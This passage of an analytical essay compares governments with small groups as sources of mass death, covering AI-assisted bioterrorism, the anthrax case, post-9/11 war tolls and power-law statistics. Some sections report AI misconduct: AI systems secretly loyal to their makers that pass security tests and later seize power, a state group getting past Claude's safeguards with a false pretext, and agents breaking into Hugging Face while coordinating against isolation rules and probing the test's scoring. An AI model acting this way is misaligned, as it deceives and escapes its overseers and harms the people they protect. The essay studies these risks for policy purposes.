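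Hanson also worried that extreme but unlikely disasters may be a bad basis for policy, just as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. Bostrom describes disasters that stronger government might prevent but says almost nothing about those it might cause, on the grounds that people already know about them. Hanson answered that the disasters government might cause deserve an equally imaginative search. Caplan's thousand-year dictatorship is one example. Nobody has a good method for weighing one remote catastrophe against another, and Hanson suggested studying the policy world's poor response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios of the kind Joy had publicized.

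### Why those who could kill millions rarely want to

The calculation above assumed that every capable person is equally likely to attack. Amodei disagrees. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and that the two may be negatively correlated, meaning that people who have one are less likely than average to have the other. He thinks this has kept people safe so far. Joy's essay affected him deeply, although he finds it too pessimistic and rejects relinquishment.

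Someone capable of releasing a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a disciplined character and a promising career. They have a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. A disturbed young man who does want to kill strangers can commit a school shooting, but he probably couldn't finish the degree. There are exceptions, such as Kaczynski, who avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Another is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. But none of them used a contagious disease. Seiichi Endo, a cult member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola and failed.

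Amodei fears that AI will separate ability from education and character. Basic information about pathogens is already public, and he doesn't think a list of facts would be enough. He worries about a model that could guide an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong. The disturbed loner would then have something like an expert's ability without the career and temperament that make experts safe. In the earlier calculation, both *N* and the average *p* would grow, because the newcomers would include people more inclined to violence than virologists are.

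One objection is that many terrorists are well educated, which seems to contradict the negative correlation. Amodei replies that if an attack is hard, the people who succeed at it must be capable. Suppose a thousand people want to carry out a difficult attack and only 20 have the skill. Everyone who succeeds will come from those 20, so a researcher who studied only successful attackers would miss the other 980 and conclude that killers are clever. Amodei cites school shootings as a sign that people with little ability commit crimes that require little ability. The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show how many would-be attackers lack the skill.

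### Whether they would use it

Amodei thinks critics have overlooked the best objection to his argument, which is that malicious people might not carry out a biological attack even if AI made one possible. An attacker would be reasonably likely to infect himself and couldn't easily choose his victims. A disease doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent men. The work could also take months and require more patience than most disturbed people have. Changes in the kinds of murder people commit also seem to have little to do with technology. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and often imitated one another. Mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s while serial killing declined, and Amodei knows of no technological change that explains the switch.

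He considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and people have already used AI models in attacks, though not biological ones. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Advances in biology might also let attackers target people of a particular ancestry with a disease, which would attract a different kind of killer. Even if the motive to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, he writes, it only has to appear once. He would bet against an immediate attack once the means become widely available, but across millions of people and several years he sees a serious risk of a major one.

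"Only once" overstates the case a little. One person has to have the motive, stick with the plan, avoid the police and succeed, and most attempts would probably fail at one of these steps. Persistence matters most, because the model Amodei describes supplies knowledge but not persistence. Someone who gives up on a chemistry course may also give up on a months-long project, even with an excellent tutor. That would keep part of the old protection in place, at least until AI systems could do most of the work themselves. Imitation has kept mass killers away from biology so far, but it could draw them towards it after one widely publicized success. Bostrom expected a first attack to lead to others for the same reason.

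Amodei worries about small groups, though he thinks people who use AI to seize power are probably the greater concern. He explains in a footnote why the two threats come from different people. Seizing power means becoming stronger than everyone else, so the main threat comes from those who are already strong. But if causing harm is much easier than preventing it, weak attackers can be destructive too. Defenders then have to stop every attacker, and the most numerous attackers are likely to be small. He believes attack is easier than defense in biology and is less sure about cyberattacks.

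### Dividing up the biological risk

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on preventing biological catastrophes, has made rough numerical estimates of who would be responsible for a catastrophe that killed a substantial fraction of all humans.

| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers | about 80% | 65–95% |
| State weapons programs | about 15% | 5–25% |
| Accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists | about 5% | 1–10% |

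He gives accidents a small share because he thinks a disease that could kill so many people would have to be designed deliberately. Scientists who alter viruses to study them are usually imitating what nature might produce, so an escape would be unlikely to do much more damage than a natural pandemic. He names one exception, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Existing organisms might have no way to break them down. Some well-intentioned scientists once hoped to create them, but Snyder-Beattie thinks recent efforts have greatly reduced the chance that anyone will.

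He assigns state programs a larger share of the risk because they have sometimes pursued terrible weapons. Governments have usually preferred weapons that don't spread from person to person, because a contagious one could kill their own people. But the Soviet Union worked on genetically engineered smallpox, so he doesn't find this very reassuring. Still, building such a weapon is a long way from using it, and he thinks deliberate use is about as likely as the deliberate use of nuclear weapons. He attributes more than 80 percent of the risk from states to accidental or unauthorized release, so deliberate use by a government makes up less than 3 percent of his total.

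Biological attacks by non-state attackers have been very rare and have done little damage, which Snyder-Beattie attributes mostly to the limits of technology. He believes that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that AI could make those means much easier to get. His argument is close to Amodei's, and he doesn't say how many such people there are, so his 80 percent adds little independent support to Amodei's case. It does show how someone who accepts the argument weighs this danger against the others.

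Snyder-Beattie warns readers not to take the numbers too literally, and says that they rest more on "vibes and heuristics" than on firm principles. His definition of a catastrophe also excludes almost everything in Rummel's record. Even the Chinese famine of 1958–62, on Rummel's figure, killed only a little over one percent of the people then alive. The shares also don't measure how likely such a catastrophe is. If the chance over a century were one in a thousand, private attackers would account for 0.8 in a thousand. Someone could therefore accept the 80 percent share for private attackers and still forecast that governments will kill more people than they will over the next century, as long as biological catastrophes on that scale are unlikely enough.

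He adds that a government desperate enough to release a contagious weapon might well be using nuclear weapons at the same time, and he suggests that the risk to humanity's survival could be highest when several catastrophes happen together. If so, a small chance of deliberate use by states may matter more than its share suggests. His division covers only human attackers, although they might have a great deal of help from AI. He puts AI systems that act as attackers themselves in a separate category, which he thinks might end up larger than the other three combined.

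## Objections to choosing between governments and individuals

Snyder-Beattie's division of the risk assumes that either governments or individuals cause each disaster, but often both contribute. The anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, the deadliest biological attack by a private person, seem to have come from a US Army laboratory. The wars that followed September 11 killed hundreds of times as many people as the hijackers did. Such cases suggest that "governments or individuals?" may be the wrong question.

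### An attacker on the government payroll

In February 2010, the Justice Department, the FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service closed the anthrax case. In *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, they repeated their finding that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had studied anthrax for many years at the Army's research institute for infectious diseases. According to a Justice Department statement on the legal research blog beSpacific, he was the sole suspect when he died of an overdose in July 2008, and the case against him never went before a jury.

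The main evidence was a flask of spores. At first, scientists had no method good enough to trace the anthrax in the letters. Researchers then developed one for the case, and by 2007 investigators had concluded that the spores came from a single batch that Ivins had made and looked after, according to the official summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* page lists a chart of the hours Ivins spent in his laboratory at night. Investigators thought his late hours before the mailings showed that he was preparing the letters.

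Tracing spores to a flask doesn't show who opened it, so the investigators also had to rule out the other scientists who could have used the material. They had already wrongly pursued one scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him. Ivins's lawyers disputed the accusation. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the laboratory work and concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that their conclusion rested on the whole investigation. Ivins is the most likely culprit, but he was never tried.

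If the FBI is right, Ivins acted as a private individual, without orders, but the Army had given him the training, equipment and anthrax. Snyder-Beattie would count a contagious version of this crime under state programs, because he includes unauthorized releases there. Even if every accidental or unauthorized release in his state share were an insider attack, which they surely aren't, counting them as private would raise the private share only from 80 percent to a little over 90.

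The insider problem matters more for policy than for the ranking. A government that fears a biological attack pays people to study dangerous diseases. Very few of these people would ever hurt anyone, but their work gives them the ability to carry out such an attack, which Amodei's disturbed loner lacks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that the number of high-risk laboratories and the frequency of dangerous incidents are both still growing.

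### Small groups that become governments

Seizing a state by force has usually taken many people, even when only a few planned it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But officers balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a handful of people could do without that cooperation. Tom Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. He and his coauthors have three routes in mind:

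- A head of state or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, which is the danger that Amodei and Barak described.
- The leaders of an AI project train systems to be secretly loyal to them. The systems behave normally in security tests, the army buys them, and they turn on the government once they control enough weapons.
- A few officials or executives keep the most capable AI to themselves. They use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone else can, and they gain power until a coup is easy.

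Someone on the second or third route might hold no public office before the coup, and so would be a non-state actor until they became the government. Any killing after that would be counted as state killing in a tally like Rummel's.

Something similar has already happened without AI. The Bolsheviks were a political party until they seized power in 1917, and Mao's Communists were rebels until 1949. The regimes they founded account for about 139 million of the 262 million deaths in Rummel's revised total. Private groups look so harmless in the historical record partly because the most successful ones became governments. Both parties needed huge numbers of followers to win, and Davidson and his coauthors describe what happens if that requirement disappears.

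The scenario depends on AI that is much better than people at many things, and on armies that give it real weapons before they can check its loyalties. Rival companies and governments would also have capable AI and could use it to resist. Even so, it shows that the phrase "small group" is ambiguous. The phrase can cover both the presidents, generals and heads of AI companies who could attempt this kind of coup and a virologist with a grudge, who couldn't. The precautions against the two conflict, because restricting powerful AI to a few trusted people makes the virologist less dangerous and the executives more dangerous.

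### The deaths that come afterwards

*How the true cost of the war on terror was paid* (Van der Merwe, 2021) compares the roughly 3,000 deaths of September 11 with more than 900,000 in the wars that the United States then fought abroad. That is about 300 times as many. The larger number comes from the Costs of War project at Brown University. Its latest overview (Costs of War, 2026) estimates that 905,000 to 940,000 people had died from violence in these wars by 2023, including soldiers, militants and at least 409,000 civilians.

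A larger estimate adds people who died of hunger, disease and the collapse of medical care. Stephanie Savell, a co-director of the project, put the total at 4.5 to 4.7 million in a 2023 report, *How Death Outlives War*. Nobody counted the extra deaths. In a press text republished in Common Dreams' *Deaths in Post-9/11 War Zones Top 4.5 Million*, the project explained that it had assumed four indirect deaths for each direct one, and it described the result as rough. Applied to 905,000 to 940,000 direct deaths, that ratio gives Savell's range of 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths. In most well-documented wars since the early 1990s, indirect deaths have been between three and fifteen times the direct ones. Those ratios would give 2.7 to 14 million indirect deaths, so the report's narrow range understates the uncertainty.

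Savell explains that a better method wasn't available because measuring excess deaths requires knowing how many people were dying before the war, and Afghanistan last attempted a census in 1979. Even violent deaths are hard to count. For the period between 2003 and 2006, one study estimated that about 600,000 Iraqis died from violence, while another estimated 151,000. She also declines to divide the blame among the warring parties, or to separate the effects of war from those of sanctions, drought and bad government. Her total therefore isn't an estimate of how many people the United States killed.

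The war in Afghanistan clearly followed from September 11, but the link to Iraq is less direct. According to an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, the United States began the Iraq war partly because officials wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The article gives the death toll as about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. This mistaken belief therefore contributed to more than 60 times as many deaths as September 11. Anyone who warns governments about private attackers should keep this case in mind.

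The deaths in the Afghanistan war are hard to assign to one side. The United States would almost certainly not have invaded if al-Qaeda had not attacked, and most of the people who died in the war would probably have lived if American leaders had chosen a more limited response. If we attribute to each side every death that would not have happened without its decision, each is responsible for nearly the whole toll, and the two shares add up to almost twice the number of people who died.

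No one can simply multiply the toll of a future attack by 300 either, because the response depends on who the attackers are, where they shelter, and what the victims' government wanted to do anyway. After Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, the Japanese police arrested its members and the courts tried them, and there was no war. An engineered epidemic might be especially dangerous in this respect, because a government that couldn't tell who had released it might blame a rival state.

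### Governments as customers

State-sponsored groups can also misuse commercial AI tools, though people who discuss access to AI often assume that governments have their own tools and that the danger from commercial ones lies with private users. Anthropic described one such case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

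The law firm Paul, Weiss summarizes Anthropic's report of the attack in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. A hacking group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defenses. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. If the remaining human work is what limits such a campaign, the same number of hackers could attack five to ten times as many targets.

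Anthropic made the attribution itself, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind it. The campaign was also espionage, so it provides little direct evidence about killing. But it shows that a state with skilled hackers might still want a commercial model to save labor. A company that screens its users only for amateurs with violent fantasies would miss customers like these, who are competent and have a plausible cover story.

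A more worrying example followed in September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed five cases in which foreign scientists tried to get around Claude's restrictions on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, according to Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026). The company refused the requests and closed the accounts, but acknowledged that the scientists' motives may have been innocent, since the same knowledge can help in making vaccines. The Greek news site Enikos, retelling a New York Times analysis, reports that the requests seem to have come from state laboratories. Even if they did, that wouldn't prove that any government was working on a weapon, because many ordinary virologists work in state laboratories, and one of them might have acted without his employer's knowledge, as the FBI believes Ivins did.

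### Who gets the attention

Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, write that AI companies and their advisers focus too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" model. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), they welcome the companies' work on pandemics but believe that it leaves states and organized terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

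Part of their argument is that testing whether a model helps make a contagious virus reveals little about whether it helps make a chemical weapon or an improvised bomb, because the steps are different. They say that some companies publish pandemic test results without saying whether their models could assist a chemical or explosive attack. Such an attack could still kill many people, and someone who tries one today may be practicing for a biological attack later. AI could also help users evade export controls and hide their activities, which would be useful to a government or a large organization.

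Hersman and Nelson blame the gap on missing information. Companies can see suspicious behavior by their users but have no access to classified intelligence about which states and groups are seeking weapons. Governments have the intelligence but don't fully understand the models and can't see what users do. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which security-cleared people from both sides work together to spot threats neither side would notice alone.

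Their article doesn't measure the imbalance, but examples of the focus they describe are easy to find. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers only "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". It includes a warning that this is one narrow route to harm, and that anthrax attacks and misuse by states need their own analysis. Concentrating on one scenario is reasonable for a single report, but it becomes a problem if everybody chooses the same one.

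An AI company that wants to know how much harm its product adds also has a good reason to start with amateurs. A model that explains laboratory work might help an amateur a great deal, but it adds little to a state weapons program that already employs experts. CNAS gives a second reason. Biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, so states are unlikely to use them on a large scale soon, while terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly tried to. The espionage campaign weakens the first reason somewhat, because those hackers gained speed rather than knowledge.

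Al Mauroni, who writes about weapons of mass destruction, is unconvinced by either side. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he doubts that the proposed partnerships will ever exist, and asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want an AI-designed weapon when agents known for decades would serve them well enough. He also challenges readers to "name one" terrorist group with such ambitions. He would rather direct intelligence work at particular states and groups, and spend money on laboratory security. His challenge is fair, but it would be hard to answer without secret information, and Aum Shinrikyo was not widely known as a threat before it attacked.

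### Attackers whom nobody sent

All of these cases involve a person who decided to act. In July 2026, however, AI agents working for OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI took several days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It found that they had exchanged messages beforehand, although they were supposed to be working in isolation. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

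One could classify this as an accident by a private actor, like a leak from a company's laboratory. That works for assigning legal responsibility but less well for prevention, because the usual safeguards are designed to detect malicious customers, and there wasn't one. The danger came from the agents' goal, how many were running, and what they could reach.

The break-in at a software company killed no one and was far from a catastrophe. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, no AI agent is publicly known to have started a biological weapons project by itself, bought the materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent, or released a pathogen. The article identifies the nearer danger as AI agents with broad research goals, outside tools and weak supervision, which might take a dangerous step no one asked for.

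Human and machine threats could also combine. Zvi warns that a powerful AI might take over without being told to, and this applies to plotters as well as dictators. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters couldn't easily use people to control the AI while it was seizing power for them.

### How much of the comparison survives

Careful definitions can handle several of these cases. Sorting attackers by whose orders they follow puts Ivins with private attackers, while sorting them by where they got their means puts him with governments. Either rule works if applied consistently. The Chinese hackers remain a state threat whatever software they use. Hersman and Nelson are arguing about where people should spend their effort, and they could be right about that even if lone attackers turned out to be the greatest danger.

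The wars after September 11 are a stronger objection, because they undermine any ranking that assigns each death to a single actor and compares the totals. We can still ask how many lives a particular precaution would save, such as catching a terrorist cell or restraining a government's response. But either precaution could save some of the same lives, so the lives saved can't be divided into one share for states and another for individuals.

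The coup argument refutes a different assumption, that size distinguishes dangerous small groups from dangerous states. The head of an AI company and a lone attacker are both individuals, but the company head might be able to take over a government, while the attacker could at most attack it. Comparing governments with individuals as if these two belonged in the same category will lead to bad advice about who should have access to powerful AI.

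AI agents don't change how human attackers rank against each other, but if the agents turn out to be as dangerous as Snyder-Beattie thinks they might be, neither governments nor individuals are the greatest threat.

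## What past death tolls can and cannot forecast

The simplest way to compare how many people governments and private attackers are likely to kill is to take the average number of deaths each has caused per year and assume it will stay the same. This works for traffic accidents, where one year looks much like the next, but it works badly for wars and terrorist attacks, because a few enormous events account for a large share of the deaths and the next enormous event may be bigger than any so far.

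### Heavy tails and power laws

Adult heights cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. City populations vary far more. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) gives the example of the 600 largest cities in the United States, which averaged about 166,000 people in 2000. If city populations clustered around their average as heights do, the largest city would have had about 780,000 people, but New York had eight million. The paper also gives the reverse example, in which heights follow the same pattern as city populations and the average height stays the same. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimeters tall.

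Statisticians call a spread like that of cities *heavy-tailed*, because a few very large cases account for much of the total. A *power law* is a heavy-tailed pattern in which each tenfold rise in size makes a case rarer by the same factor. If the factor is 100, then for every 100 attacks that kill at least ten people, one kills at least 100, and for every 100 of those, one kills at least 1,000. Researchers usually describe a power law by its exponent, α. The number of events of exactly size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, which makes

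**share of events of size x or larger ∝ x^−(α − 1)**

Events ten times as large are therefore rarer by a factor of 10^(α − 1), which is 100 when α is 3 and 10 when α is 2.

Events that are ten times larger cause more deaths in total than the smaller ones only if they are less than ten times rarer. They cause 40% as many deaths if they are 25 times rarer, and twice as many if they are five times rarer. In the second case, most of the expected deaths come from the largest events, including some that haven't happened yet.

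### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and his colleagues used a database of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. By June 2006 it held more than 28,000 attacks, 9,101 of them deadly. The average deadly attack killed about four people. The worst, in New York on September 11, killed 2,749. The database lists the three sites attacked that day separately. Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, a power law with an exponent of 2.38 fitted the death tolls well.

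The pattern held through the fall of communism, the end of many terrorist groups and changes in weapons. Severe attacks came about a week apart between 1977 and 1997 and about five days apart between 1998 and 2006, a small difference given how much the gaps varied. These figures are close to the data series Robin Hanson asked for when he doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, and they support his doubt, at least up to 2006.

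Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether September 11 was an outlier, since it killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack in their data. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the one on New York, and drew a new list of the same length at random from the rest, allowing repeats. They fitted a curve to the attacks on this list that killed at least ten people, and used it to calculate the chance that a set of attacks as large as the original would include one with at least 2,749 deaths. They did this 10,000 times because the answer depends heavily on which large attacks are on the list.

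With a power law, the estimated chance of at least one such attack in those 40 years was about 30 percent. Two other heavy-tailed curves fitted the data about as well and gave 11 and 19 percent, while a version with the cutoff estimated from the data gave 35 percent. Using only attacks before September 11 gave a similar estimate. So someone using this method in 2000 would have thought an attack of that size quite possible, although nothing like it was on record.

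The same paper forecast the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021. If deadly attacks continued at their 2007 rate of about 2,000 a year, the chance was 19 to 46 percent, depending on the curve. At 400 attacks a year it was 4 to 12 percent, and at 10,000 a year it was 64 to 94 percent. No such attack happened, but this is only weak evidence about the method, because in the middle scenario a decade without one was more likely than not under every curve.

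### Wars

The tail for wars is much heavier. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. September 11, with just under 3,000 deaths, would have been too small to include. Most of the conflicts are civil wars or wars between states, and the paper's definition requires a government on at least one side. The paper adds a few cases of violence by dictators against their own citizens, including Stalin's and Mao's.

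They report a shape parameter of about 1.5 for conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. Its inverse, about 0.67, corresponds to α − 1, so a conflict ten times larger is only about 4.6 times rarer. The raw dates roughly agree, since conflicts that killed at least a million people came 34 years apart on average, and those that killed at least ten million came 133 years apart, about four times as long.

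An exponent this low has an absurd consequence if nothing limits it. Each tenfold step up in size adds more expected deaths than the step before, without end, and the average war kills an infinite number of people. Since no war can kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of deaths so that the whole world population, 7.2 billion in 2015, lies at infinity:

**z = L − H × log((H − y) / (H − L))**

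Here *y* is a conflict's death toll, *L* is the smallest toll they count and *H* is the world population. For ordinary wars *z* is almost the same as *y*, but it grows without limit as *y* approaches *H*. They fitted their curve to *z* and then converted the result back to *y*. With each toll scaled to today's population, past conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths killed 17.7 million people on average. The average they estimated from the curve was 36.9 million, about twice as high, because the worst possible war is not yet in the record. If they are right, averaging past tolls understates the danger from war as well.

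Disputed figures, like Rummel's, and missing records affect the total death tolls more than the shape of the distribution. Cirillo and Taleb reran their analysis with each toll picked at random between the lowest and highest published estimates, and again after dropping up to a tenth of the large conflicts, and the tail stayed about as heavy. They also found no trend in the timing of large wars over the past 500 years, which contradicts Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came about 93 years apart on average, so 60 years without one doesn't show that the risk has fallen.

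### Extending the two curves

Clauset and Woodard's power law, which has an exponent of 2.4, implies one attack the size of September 11 about every 110 years at the average pace of 1968 to 2007. Under this law, an attack ten times larger than another is about 25 times (10^1.4) rarer. An attack that killed a million people would be about 333 times larger than September 11, and so about 3,400 times (333^1.4) rarer. At the average pace, a private attack of that size would come about once in 400,000 years. At the 2007 pace, which was six times faster, it would come about once in 70,000 years, whereas conflicts on that scale have come every 34 years.

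The dividing line of ten explains why the gap is so large. For terrorism, each tenfold step up in size contributes about 40 percent as many expected deaths as the step before, so ordinary attacks account for most of the total. For war, each step contributes more than twice as many as the one before. Someone who extends both curves will conclude that governments will keep causing nearly all the deaths and that private attackers will rarely match them.

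The answer depends heavily on which attacks are included. Clauset and his colleagues also fitted a curve to chemical and biological attacks alone and found an exponent of about 1.5.

| Events | A tenfold larger event is rarer by | An event of a million is rarer than one of 3,000 by |
|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks (deaths) | about 25 times | about 3,400 times |
| Wars and other conflicts (deaths) | about 5 times | about 50 times |
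| Chemical and biological attacks (dead and injured) | about 3 times | about 18 times |

On that curve, a chemical or biological attack with a million casualties would come about once in 2,000 years, rather than once in 400,000. But the curve rests on only 19 attacks and counts the injured as well as the dead. The authors also consider its largest entry, about 5,000 casualties in the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, to be too high. They put the standard error of the exponent at 0.2, and a change of that size in either direction moves the estimate to once in 130 years or once in 32,000. Clauset and Woodard make the fair point that chemical and biological attacks have been so rare at every size that their rarity outweighs their heavy tail, but 19 attacks are too few to settle the question.

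### What the extrapolation takes for granted

Clauset and Woodard assume that the odds of an attack reaching a given death toll never change. Several statisticians who commented on their paper questioned this, according to Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*. Clauset and Woodard also questioned it, writing that it would be foolish to believe the assumption in a strong sense over very long periods, because technology, population and politics all change. They defended it as a reasonable approximation for the whole world over a few decades. The figure of once in 400,000 years assumes that this year's odds are the same as those of 1968 to 2007, but not that they stay fixed for 400,000 years.

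A power law also sets no upper limit on deaths, although every weapon has one. A truck bomb can kill only the people near it, however long the plotters prepare. The curve for terrorism gives a small chance of an attack that kills a million people. That chance is almost certainly too high for bombs, but it could be far too low for a contagious disease. Technology can also change the limit, as Cirillo and Taleb point out for wars. A war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, but a conflict in the Middle East could now start a world war.

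The sample must also cover the kind of events that could include the worst case, even if the worst case hasn't happened yet. Earlier attacks gave some warning of September 11 because the people, aims and methods were broadly similar. The heaviest bombs dropped before August 1945 weighed about ten tons, and a curve fitted to the earlier bombs would not have predicted the Hiroshima bomb, which exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The warning came from physics, with the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938.

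### Kaufman, Grilo and the choice of reference class

Kaufman called his essay *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* because he thinks engineered pandemics are like that bomb. "Out of distribution" is a statistical term for a case unlike those in the data. He compared the deadliest private attacks with other disasters, such as the dam failures after Typhoon Nina in 1975, which killed between 25,000 and 250,000 people, and the Black Death, which killed between 75 and 200 million. He conceded it was "a pretty strong claim" that a kind of attack that had killed at most five people could one day kill everyone. He makes it because he expects laboratory work to get easier and a new kind of attacker to appear, one who wants humanity to end and sees no point in smaller attacks.

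Vasco Grilo argued from the record of past attacks that a terrorist attack was extremely unlikely to cause human extinction. If death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, an attack that killed all eight billion people would be about a billion times rarer than one as deadly as September 11.

In his reply to Kaufman, Grilo didn't deny that technology could change the odds, but he said the effect would depend on how quickly people adopted safety measures, several of which Kaufman had proposed, and on how the balance between attack and defense developed. He also wanted to see research on biological risk that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned. One aim of the research was to list possible "phase transitions", changes that would make historical base rates useless. A researcher on the project had estimated how many terrorist groups would seek biological weapons over the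 next 30 years, but not how many people their attacks might kill.

Grilo quoted the example of a phase transition in which the taboo on biological weapons collapsed completely and armies came to treat them as normal. That would make governments more dangerous, so a break with the past would not necessarily mean that lone attackers become the main threat.

Both reference classes have serious faults. The record of all terrorist attacks consists mostly of bombings and shootings. In the 2006 data, explosives and firearms account for 87 percent of the attacks that hurt anyone, and chemical or biological weapons for 0.2 percent. There is little reason to expect a curve fitted to this record to hold for a disease that spreads by itself. Kaufman's class, private releases of a disease that could kill everyone, has no members, so no past event could count against his forecast. People have also made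 similar claims about many technologies that turned out to be harmless.

### When to stop trusting a base rate

Even slight doubt about the fitted curve can greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the old pattern will continue, and thinks that if it doesn't, a private attack will kill a million people about once a century. The old pattern contributes one chance in 400,000 per year of such an attack, while the one percent of doubt contributes one chance in 10,000, which is 40 times as much. The estimate then depends little on the curve's exact exponent and mostly on how likely the pattern is to break and how bad things would be afterwards. A history of bombings provides little evidence about either.

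The same numbers also support Grilo's side. One chance in 10,000 is still about 300 times lower than the historical rate for conflicts that kill a million people. On these assumptions, even someone certain that the break will come should expect such conflicts about three times as often as such attacks. To rank private attackers as the greater danger, one has to believe both that a break is likely and that the attacks after it will be frequent or will kill far more than a million people. Many people who worry about engineered diseases believe this, but they have to argue for both claims.

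A base rate deserves less trust when someone can name the factor that kept the numbers low and show that it is changing. The existence of a new technology isn't enough, since people have long had modern guns, cars and aircraft, and the pattern of terrorist attacks has persisted through a good deal of technical change. For biology, Kaufman names the difficulty of the work as that factor, so the relevant evidence is whether people without training can now do things they couldn't do before. That evidence is in dispute. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that it is hard to identify the barriers to biological attacks and even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

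One proposed explanation for the power law also suggests how the pattern might break. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed that terrorists and governments compete over which planned attacks take place. Longer planning can make an attack deadlier, but it also gives the police more time to stop it. If possible deaths rise exponentially with planning time and the chance of success falls exponentially, the death tolls of the attacks that happen follow a power law whose exponent depends only on those two rates.

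The observed pattern for terrorism would arise if each tenfold rise in possible deaths took an extra year of planning and one plot in 25 survived each extra year. If a new tool cut that extra year to six months, one plot in five would survive the extra planning. The tail for terrorism would then be nearly as heavy as the tail for war, and an attack that killed a million people would be about 60 times rarer than one on the scale of September 11, instead of 3,400 times rarer. The planning times are invented, and *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), a later paper on the same problem, states that researchers know very little about the social processes behind the pattern. This example also assumes that the police are the main obstacle, but in biology the main obstacle may be plotters' inability to do the work. Even so, it shows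 how a tool could change the odds sharply without making anyone more violent.

Evidence of a break from the historical pattern should therefore appear in attack plots before it appears in deaths. Investigators would find smaller groups getting further in less time, or people without scientific training failing late in a project instead of at the start. A heavier tail in the death-toll data would appear later and might not come in time, because the attackers Kaufman describes would skip the small attacks that make a trend visible.

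Years without a serious attempt can also be evidence against his forecast, but only if he expects attempts to be frequent. If he expects easy access to the means to lead to ten serious attempts a year, two or three years without any would be strong evidence that he is wrong. If he expects one every 20 years, a decade without any would be almost no evidence against him.

### A bet on a biological disaster

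Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack, according to Ostertag in *All We Have Is Each Other*. Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017, with the winnings to go to charity. Under the terms, public health bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) would count the casualties, ideally including people who needed hospital treatment but not indirect deaths.

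Pinker argued largely from base rates. He listed the few cases on record: a poisoning by the Rajneeshee cult that made 751 people ill and killed nobody, the anthrax letters that killed five, and a leak from a Soviet weapons program that killed 66. He wrote that the odds are against an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened. He also thought that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them could engineer a disease.

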